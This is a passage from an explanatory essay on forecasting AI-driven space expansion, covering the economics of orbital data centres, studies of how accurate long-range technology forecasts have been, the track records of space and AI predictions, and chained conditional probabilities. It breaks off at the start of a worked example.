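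More realistically, AI companies could pay for cheap launch, which settlers would also need. NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon with Starship from as early as 2028, and Musk wants to use it to carry people to Mars. A ship bound for Mars has to refuel in orbit, so cheaper launches would save money on every tanker flight. If refuelling took ten flights, an invented number, they would cost $410 million at $41 million each with a new upper stage every time. The total would fall to $76 million if each upper stage flew 25 times.

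However, SpaceX had spent years developing Starship before anyone planned a large orbital data centre, and Starlink and NASA would still need the rocket if the AI boom ended. Demand from AI could make Starship fly more often and become cheaper sooner. That would help expansion into space through AI companies' spending, without the faster research or robot labour in the larger prediction.

Orbital data centres would not solve most of the hard problems of space colonisation. They need no people in space, lunar mines or self-replicating machines. Workers on Earth would build all the satellites, which would each burn up after about five years, so machinery would not accumulate in space. The lack of furnace linings and chip plants holds back lunar industry far more than the cost of transport does.

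Cheap launch would lower the cost of sending a factory's first machines to the Moon, but it could also make lunar industry less attractive. A lunar factory selling solar panels to data centres in Earth orbit would have to compete with panels made on Earth and launched for $50 to $100 per kilogram.

The data centres could advance industry in space most through their need for repairs. BCG rates robotic servicing in orbit at only four or five on NASA's nine-point scale of technical readiness, and expects it to take more than ten years to mature, partly because there are too few customers. A large fleet losing 9 percent of its chips a year would create demand. If robots could replace the chips and leave the panels and radiators in place, operators would have much less to launch, and engineers would gain experience with machines that maintain other machines far from any human technician.

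## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody can check Musk's prediction about orbital computing until 2029, but enough time has passed to check many older technology forecasts. People who have done so disagree about how accurate the forecasts were, partly because they disagree about what counts as being right.

### Scoring a forecast

When a forecaster states a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

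$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or by playing safe. If an event really has a chance $q$ of happening, someone who states $p$ will score on average

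$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $p$ equals $q$. The second depends on how rare the event is. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.09 for something that happens one time in ten, so it is easier to get a good score on rare events.

A Brier score, where lower is better, means little without a baseline. Suppose one country in a group of ten has a revolution. Someone who gave each country a 10 percent chance would average 0.09 without knowing anything about them. Someone who gave 60 percent to the right country and 10 percent to each of the others would average 0.025, and the gap between the two scores reflects knowledge of the countries. Other possible baselines are a forecast of no change, a simple trend line, or a poll of people who aren't experts.

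### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. His employer, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts when making grants. He found a few systematic studies and commissioned another, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of them.

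Many old forecasts are too vague to be judged right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have fulfilled that prediction in any of several decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

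Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1980 a forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers Muehlhauser commissioned couldn't find a count for exactly that year. A simple right-or-wrong mark can also mislead. Another forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was wrong, but only by about 4 percent.

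Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so Muehlhauser couldn't measure their calibration. Words like "possibly" don't help, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

The forecasts usually lacked baselines too, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell hard forecasts from easy ones. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the results.

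Long-range forecasting may still be possible, but most arguments about it rely on hand-picked examples, as Denain and Ho's case for exploratory engineering did. Such examples can support either optimism or pessimism, because some past forecasts succeeded and others failed.

### The Year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published a famous list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts mark each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average mark of 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate.

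The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably endorse 90 to 95 percent of the 100 forecasts on their main list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of them to come true. His main evidence is a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances of 17 to 83 percent. The innovations on the main list must therefore have seemed more than 83 percent likely to them.

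If they gave each of the 100 a 90 percent chance, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more generous reading, in which they meant as little as 65 percent, but that would still give a score of 0.29.

So they were badly overconfident, but they may still have been good at choosing innovations. If well-informed people in 1967 would have given each item a 20 percent chance, getting 45 right was impressive, but nobody polled such people at the time. Items marked 3 on Albright's scale, meaning they hadn't happened yet but still might, were also counted as misses. That is fair for a claim about the year 2000, but not for a claim that something will happen eventually.

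### Is the record of futurists fine or poor?

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test this, he asked Arb Research to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They had thought a lot about the future but were famous for their stories, so he wasn't selecting people for their accuracy.

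Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (people already knew it) to 5 (no trend behind it). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

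| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also thought that vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw people contacting friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, but he also imagined huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea. Heinlein contradicted himself, predicting in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that we would probably still be looking for a cure.

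Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, found Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. Arb, in Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and that the verdict depends on his judgment of how hard the predictions were. Many of Clarke's correct predictions, for example, were that progress would be fairly unexciting.

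The marking is also subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and mark the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Ten matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same mark as Arb did. The model had marked more harshly until Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring its marks closer to Arb's.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, also from 2022. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and gave no credit for predictions that were only roughly right. Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The other five futurists had mostly been too vague, made too few checkable predictions, or predicted too far ahead.

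For contrast, Luu picked some people he remembered as accurate, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 percent of his 2004 predictions about his own industry right. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against other people's extreme claims. This approach is good for accuracy, but it would not have led him to predict the internet.

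### Why the percentages differ

Luu's futurists include none of Arb's three writers, and the scores also depend on the marking rules. Luu estimates that Yegge would have scored 78 to 89 percent, instead of 50, if he had received credit for getting the general direction right. If Arb's near misses count as failures, Asimov's score falls from 44 percent to 35 and Clarke's from 47 to 40.

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary even more. A much-repeated claim counts 127 of 147 predictions, or 86 percent, as correct or essentially correct. Two projects, in 2013 and 2020, assessed predictions he made in 1999. Among those about 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Among those about 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record somewhere between mediocre and fine, while Luu objects that counting "weakly true" as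 true rounds up the results.

But strict marking can't fully explain the futurists' poor results, because Yegge did far better under the same rule. This is probably partly because most of his predictions were for only five to ten years ahead, though Luu replies that the futurists did badly over such periods too.

Karnofsky and Luu also ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions that come true reasonably often. If they can, a prediction as important as transformative AI deserves attention even if it is only as likely to be right as Asimov's predictions were. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a futurist's picture of the world, including its details and dates, so his rule is better for judging a claim that something will happen "by 2030".

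Some evidence on dates also supports Karnofsky. Of the three writers' 25 difficult technology predictions with a definite date, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. That is a good record for such long periods, but the sample is small.

### What the inaccurate futurists had in common

Luu found that the least accurate futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about the details of each subject, and were very sure of themselves. Many assumed that exponential growth would continue. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would be adding more than a year every year. The actual rate was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Fifteen years later, he moved the date to 2029.

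Dixon made a different mistake. He was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. A forecaster who extrapolates the price of rocket launches or robots could likewise be right about the price but wrong about what people will buy.

Pessimists did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

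The people Luu found more accurate knew their subject deeply and examined their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers had graded his predictions too generously. In the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders foresaw the importance of the web browser in memos that also analysed the company's earlier failures. But knowledge wasn't always enough, and a later Microsoft chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

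### What experts foresaw over 25 years

The best test so far avoids most of the problems Muehlhauser listed. It comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had earlier found that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined toward chance within about five years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022.

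Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other highly educated forecasters.

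| Subject and period | Share of events that happened | Brier score from always stating that share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
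| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The baseline is hard to beat because it uses the true share of events, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear experts beat it easily over 10 and 25 years. They gave countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average 72 percent chance of doing so, compared with 9 percent for countries that didn't. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. Experts gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of 37 percent, and non-experts gave them 41 percent.

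Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes borders change. They suggest that a few questions might capture most of what the nuclear experts knew: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is in danger, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions and aid could change its mind. One expert wrote in 1997 that many countries could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred them, and worried most about South Asia and North Korea. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

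The more accurate forecasters also reasoned more consistently about time. If an event has a constant chance $f$ of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in $T$ periods is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

An event with a constant 10 percent chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41 percent chance of happening within 25 years. Most people raised their estimates too little as the period got longer, and the nuclear experts came closest to this calculation. A simple average of the forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, and the gain was largest over 25 years.

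The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10 percent, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Most importantly, the researchers wanted to give forecasters a fair chance, so they asked about things that change slowly, in a fairly calm period. The results show that some 25-year forecasts can beat a strong baseline, but not how often they do.

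### Forecasting something that has never happened

The nuclear forecasters had seen countries acquire the bomb before, but there has never been an intelligence explosion or a self-sustaining settlement off Earth. A closer comparison is the 1997 group's forecast of whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which nobody had done since 1945. Nuclear experts gave this a 5 percent chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better.

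But if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The researchers point out that the true risk could have been 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. At 5 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28 percent, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the experts understood the risk better.

The Brier score is also a poor guide to very unlikely events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it happens, their scores are 0.98 and almost 1.00, though the second forecaster's probability was a hundred times lower. When missing a catastrophe would matter a great deal, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is $-\ln p$ for an event that was given probability $p$ and happens. The two forecasters would score 4.6 and 9.2.

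Karnofsky expects forecasts about AI to do better than Asimov's because the people making them have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on the arguments and practised calibration. Luu doubts this helps much. He thinks some of these analyses use the same methods as the old futurists, with probabilities added afterwards. A probability is useful if it summarises detailed knowledge, but attaching one to a guess doesn't make the guess more accurate. On nuclear war, even the forecasters with the best record added little over the longest periods. Experts put the chance at 29 percent within 50 years and 40 percent within 100, while non-experts put it at 30 and 42 percent.

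The contrast between forecasts about bombs and forecasts about borders is probably the most useful finding for predicting an unprecedented event. It suggests that specialists should be better at judging steps with well-understood physical requirements, such as the cost of reaching orbit, than whether governments will permit robot factories or whether anyone will choose to live on Mars. If so, forecasts of when expansion into space will become possible would also be more trustworthy than forecasts of when it will happen.

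## How have predictions about space and about AI turned out?

Forecasters of space travel have been good at saying what was possible but very bad at saying when it would happen, nearly always expecting it too soon. Engineers understand the physics of rockets well, so space travel should be fairly easy to forecast if specialists are best at judging steps with clear physical requirements. AI forecasters also expected progress too soon for decades, but recently most of them have underestimated it.

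### Fifty years of plans for space

Not all space forecasts were too optimistic. Britain's Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before the first satellite. In 1969, the United States met President Kennedy's 1961 goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and almost everybody's expectations rose.

| Date | Prediction or plan | What happened | Main cause of the miss |
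|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Americans on Mars in the 1980s | Nobody has been to Mars | The government wouldn't pay |
| 1972 | 514 Space Shuttle flights from 1979 to 1990 | 38 flights | Engineering, made worse by a tight budget |
| 1974 | 10,000 people living in an orbital colony by 1988 | Nobody started building one | No funding and no cheap launch |
| 1989 | Back to the Moon, then on to Mars (by 2019, in a later version) | Congress refused the money | Cost and lack of support |
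| 2016 | SpaceX sends people to Mars in 2024 | Starship first reached Earth orbit in 2026 | Engineering |

Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Moon rocket, presented the 1969 plan to a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew. Two ships with nuclear engines would leave in November 1981 and reach Mars the next year. Engineers had already run such an engine on the ground, though nobody had kept a crew alive in space for anything like the two years the trip would take. President Nixon approved only the Shuttle, so the Mars plan ended before any engineering problem could stop it. The plan would have required roughly doubling NASA's budget, which was falling. In a Gallup poll taken just after the first Moon landing, 53 percent of Americans opposed paying for a trip to Mars and 39 percent favoured it.

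NASA expected each Shuttle flight to cost about $10.5 million, or $56 million in 2010 prices. The average was about $1.2 billion, roughly 21 times as much. Much of the overrun came from flying so rarely, because NASA had to pay a large workforce whether or not a Shuttle flew. The plan assumed about 43 flights a year, and the fleet managed 4.5. If every cost were fixed, that shortfall alone would multiply the cost per flight by 9.5. The remaining factor of 2.2 is a more ordinary overrun.

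The flight rate was low mainly because the Shuttle was hard to prepare for its next flight. Technicians had to inspect more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines. NASA had planned to do this in two weeks but never did it in less than 54 days. Two fatal accidents each grounded the fleet for more than two years. A tight budget also contributed. The White House allowed only about half the development cost of a fully reusable vehicle, so NASA had to settle for a design that threw away its fuel tank.

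Gerard O'Neill's forecast of orbital colonies failed partly because it depended on another forecast, that the Space Shuttle would make launches cheap. In 1974 he estimated that the first colony would cost about as much as the Apollo programme and could be ready by 1988, with much larger ones holding up to 20 million people by 2008. In September 2024 the number of people in orbit reached 19, a record at the time. The Shuttle didn't make launches cheap, and nobody offered a budget like Apollo's, so O'Neill's designs have never had a real test.

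President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative in 1989, and in 1990 he set 2019 as the deadline for reaching Mars. NASA had already produced a plan that would reportedly cost about $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress refused almost all the money. In 2004 his son, President George W. Bush, started another programme, which aimed to reach the Moon by 2020. President Obama cancelled it in 2010, when it was behind schedule and short of funds.

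These government plans are weak evidence that going to Mars is technically harder than people thought, and much better evidence that forecasters shouldn't treat a president's announcement as a commitment to 20 years of funding.

### Musk's dates for Mars

Elon Musk's forecasts are a better test of the engineering, because he controls a rocket company and plainly wants to go.

| Year of forecast | When people would reach Mars |
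|---|---|
| 2011 | 2021 at best, 2031 at worst |
| 2016 | 2025, after leaving in 2024 |
| 2020 | 2026, or 2024 with luck |
| 2022 | 2029 |
| 2024 | About 2028 |
| 2025 | 2029 at the earliest, more likely 2031 |

He also planned to land an uncrewed capsule on Mars in 2018 and two cargo ships in 2022, then to launch a Starship carrying a Tesla robot there in late 2026. SpaceX cancelled the capsule, and the other two dates passed before Starship was ready.

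One can correct for a date that keeps moving. If the predicted date slips by $s$ years for every year that passes, and the forecaster now says the event is $R$ years away, it will actually take

$$T = \frac{R}{1-s}$$

Between 2011 and 2025, Musk's earliest date moved from 2021 to 2029, so $s$ was 8/14, or about 0.57. If the slippage continues at that rate, his 2025 forecast of four years becomes a little over nine, which gives 2034. If $s$ reaches 1, the event stays equally far away and never happens.

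In February 2026, Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a self-growing city on the Moon, which it could perhaps build in under ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than 20. He said SpaceX would start on the Martian city in about five to seven years. Thirteen months earlier, he had dismissed the Moon as a distraction. He explained that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days or so, while chances to fly to Mars are much less frequent, which is a good reason for the change but was equally true in 2011.

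### What came true late

Musk has usually missed his shorter-term forecasts too, but SpaceX has delivered much of what he promised. He said the Falcon Heavy rocket would fly in 2013, and it flew in 2018. On September 28, 2019, he said he hoped Starship would reach orbit within six months. It reached orbit exactly seven years later, although several earlier flights had deliberately stopped just short of it.

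Reusable rockets are the most important success. SpaceX first landed a booster from an orbital launch in 2015 and first reflew one in 2017. In 2022 its Falcon 9 flew 60 times, well above the rate the Shuttle's planners had expected to reach in the 1980s. The planners were right that reusable hardware could fly that often, but they were wrong about the vehicle and about four decades too early. Anyone who had argued from the Shuttle's failure that frequent, reusable launch was unrealistic would also have been wrong.

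### The early AI predictions

AI's founders were at least as overconfident as the space planners. In their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, they suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves.

Two years later Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted with Allen Newell that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. The theorem prediction arguably came true in 1996, when a program settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, and nobody could reasonably deny it after the results of 2026. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person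 can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the Dartmouth proposal and four other cases, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the AI of the 1960s. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment. Dreyfus was right that the methods of his time wouldn't lead to general intelligence, but that was much less informative about methods nobody had invented yet.

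*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a more systematic study, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. If everyone in every decade says 20 years, then $s$ is 1 in the formula above, and the forecasts give no information about when AI will arrive. A review by Coefficient Giving lists two related complaints, that people always predict AI will arrive in 20 years and that they predict it will arrive just before their own deaths.

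But the comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed.

The collection also consisted mostly of predictions people chose to make in public, and someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made public predictions before 1980. Most of them were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014, but the collection counted his whole survey as one prediction. Simon and Minsky were influential, but their predictions probably make their colleagues look more foolish than they were.

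### How researchers' dates moved

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked large numbers of AI researchers the same questions, which avoids much of this selection. In these surveys, "high-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labour" means that they could do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the dates by which the combined forecasts gave each a 50 percent chance.

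| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the six years between the first two surveys, the predicted date for machine intelligence moved one year earlier. After ChatGPT appeared, it moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 24, which contradicts the idea that machine intelligence is always 20 years away. The latest survey in the series dates from December 2024, and the title of its summary, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends with "sooner than we thought".

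The dates deserve little trust. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet researchers in 2023 put the two milestones 69 years apart. Their answers also depended on the question's wording. Those asked for the year when machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for its probability by a given year implied 34. About 15 percent of the people contacted in 2023 took part, which is normal for a survey of this size, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods recommends treating the results as rough estimates. The direction in which the dates moved between surveys is more informative, because the questions stayed almost the same.

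Other forecasts differ by decades. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

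The panel's dates make AGI seem closer than the experts expected because they assume it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. On that assumption, experts gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, so their overall chance for 2039 is about $0.8 \times 0.25$, or 20 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only around 2057. The panel's AGI also covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to achieve than the milestone in the researcher surveys.

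### The last 18 months

These panels have recently underestimated AI progress on questions that can already be checked. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

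| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (researchers' median) | September 2026 |

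FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. Revenue is annualised, meaning the current rate is extended over a full year. Todd predicted higher scores than most of the other forecasters on both tests, but his predictions were still far too low. He also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous problem of this kind by the end of 2027. His Brier score for that forecast is 0.86, far worse than if he had said 50 percent.

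He blames two errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to its old rate. He also measured gains in percentage points. When a score is low, going from 2 percent to 4 takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may soon make a large jump.

Todd's conclusion needs some qualification. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group of forecasters who took part in a survey about 2025 was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They weren't typical, since their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the survey roughly tracked the worldview of *AI 2027*, the scenario Scott Alexander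 co-wrote.

*AI 2027* overestimated how quickly AI would improve but underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time.

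Some company leaders' predictions were also well off. In late 2024 Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI could already beat almost anyone at some things, but not at everything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so he has another year.

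Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. That is up to three times as long as expected, compared with 14 times for Starship's first orbit.

### Is it software against hardware?

The explanation may be partly that software can spread and improve in days, while physical projects need factories, permits and test flights. Some survey answers support this. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 expected machines to take longer to replace surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants, but less time to replace AI researchers. However, Grace and colleagues found that researchers had pushed back their dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey, including several that needed only software.

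Software can also arrive late and go over budget. The chess program that Simon predicted came 30 years late. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, found that computing projects overran their budgets by 73 percent on average, compared with 1 percent for solar power projects.

Forecasts about physical technology can be far too pessimistic, as they were for solar panels. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year and none was above 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. Over the decade, they fell by about 80 percent, compared with the 23 percent implied by the average projection. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, a level it reached in 2016.

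Driverless cars have arrived later than predicted, although most of what they lacked was software. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Musk promised a drive across the United States without human help by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix. It has since expanded to other cities, so Brin's prediction is coming true late and only in some places.

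A better explanation is how often people can afford to try something, learn from the result and try again. Manufacturers make around a billion solar panels a year. As a rough rule for such products, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 20 percent. Going from one unit to a thousand takes ten doublings, which cuts the cost by 89 percent. NASA built five Shuttles that went to space, or just over two doublings, which would cut the cost by only about 40 percent.

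Cars also get plenty of practice, but their most important failures are rare and unacceptable. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once every 90 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more dangerous, a driverless fleet would have to cover

$$-\ln(0.05) \times 90 \text{ million} \approx 270 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A language model can fail a mathematics problem a million times and nobody gets hurt. A ship that carries people to Mars has the car's problem without the car's mileage.

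This also explains the exceptions within the space industry. Falcon boosters and Starlink satellites are built or flown many times, mostly without people aboard, and both did far better than the Shuttle. It doesn't explain early AI, whose programs could be rerun easily but had too little computing power to benefit. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, it searched about 200 million chess positions a second, far more than any machine of Simon's day could. A few chosen cases can't establish the rule about repetition, though they are enough to disprove a simple rule about software and hardware.

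### Which record applies to both together?

When a forecast combines AI and space, the record of space predictions matters more than the record of AI predictions, because the space part takes most of the time. Suppose someone allows four years for AGI and ten more for building what it designs. If AGI takes half as long as expected and the building takes twice as long, the total is 22 years instead of 14. The two years saved on AGI offset little of the ten-year delay in building.

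Even within AI, progress seems slower once a result has to change the wider world. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, though they were very wrong about mathematics over the same months. Researchers don't expect the wider effects to be immediate either. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that worldwide technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 percent chance that it would within 30 years. The medians were the same in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

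The space record would be a poor guide if AI removed the causes of the old failures, which it might do for factories on Earth and machines on the Moon. If robots built thousands of similar machines, the work would be less like a one-off project and more like making solar panels, and solar progressed faster than forecast. Cheaper hardware could also reduce the need for political support, the lack of which ended the plans of 1969 and 1989. One willing company could fund a $5 billion project without the decades of support from Congress that a $500 billion project needs.

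Musk has repeatedly had to push back his date for sending people to Mars, even though he already had the company, the money and the will to do it.

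## How confident should anyone be in a chain of uncertain steps?

Musk's plan for Mars needs one company to finish one rocket and put people on it. The prediction that AI will lead to space colonisation needs five things to happen, and each depends on the ones before it. The rule for combining such steps is

$$P(\text{all five}) = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)\times P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

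The vertical bar means "given". For example, $P(3\mid 1,2)$ is the chance that AI and robots multiply physical production in a world where AI has already become very capable and sped up research. That can be much higher than the chance we would estimate today, without assuming those first two steps happen.

### A worked example

The outcomes need clear tests. Suppose human settlement means at least 1,000 people living permanently off Earth and growing most of their own food. Suppose machine expansion means machines on at least two bodies beyond Earth building their successors, with 90 percent of the mass coming from local materials.

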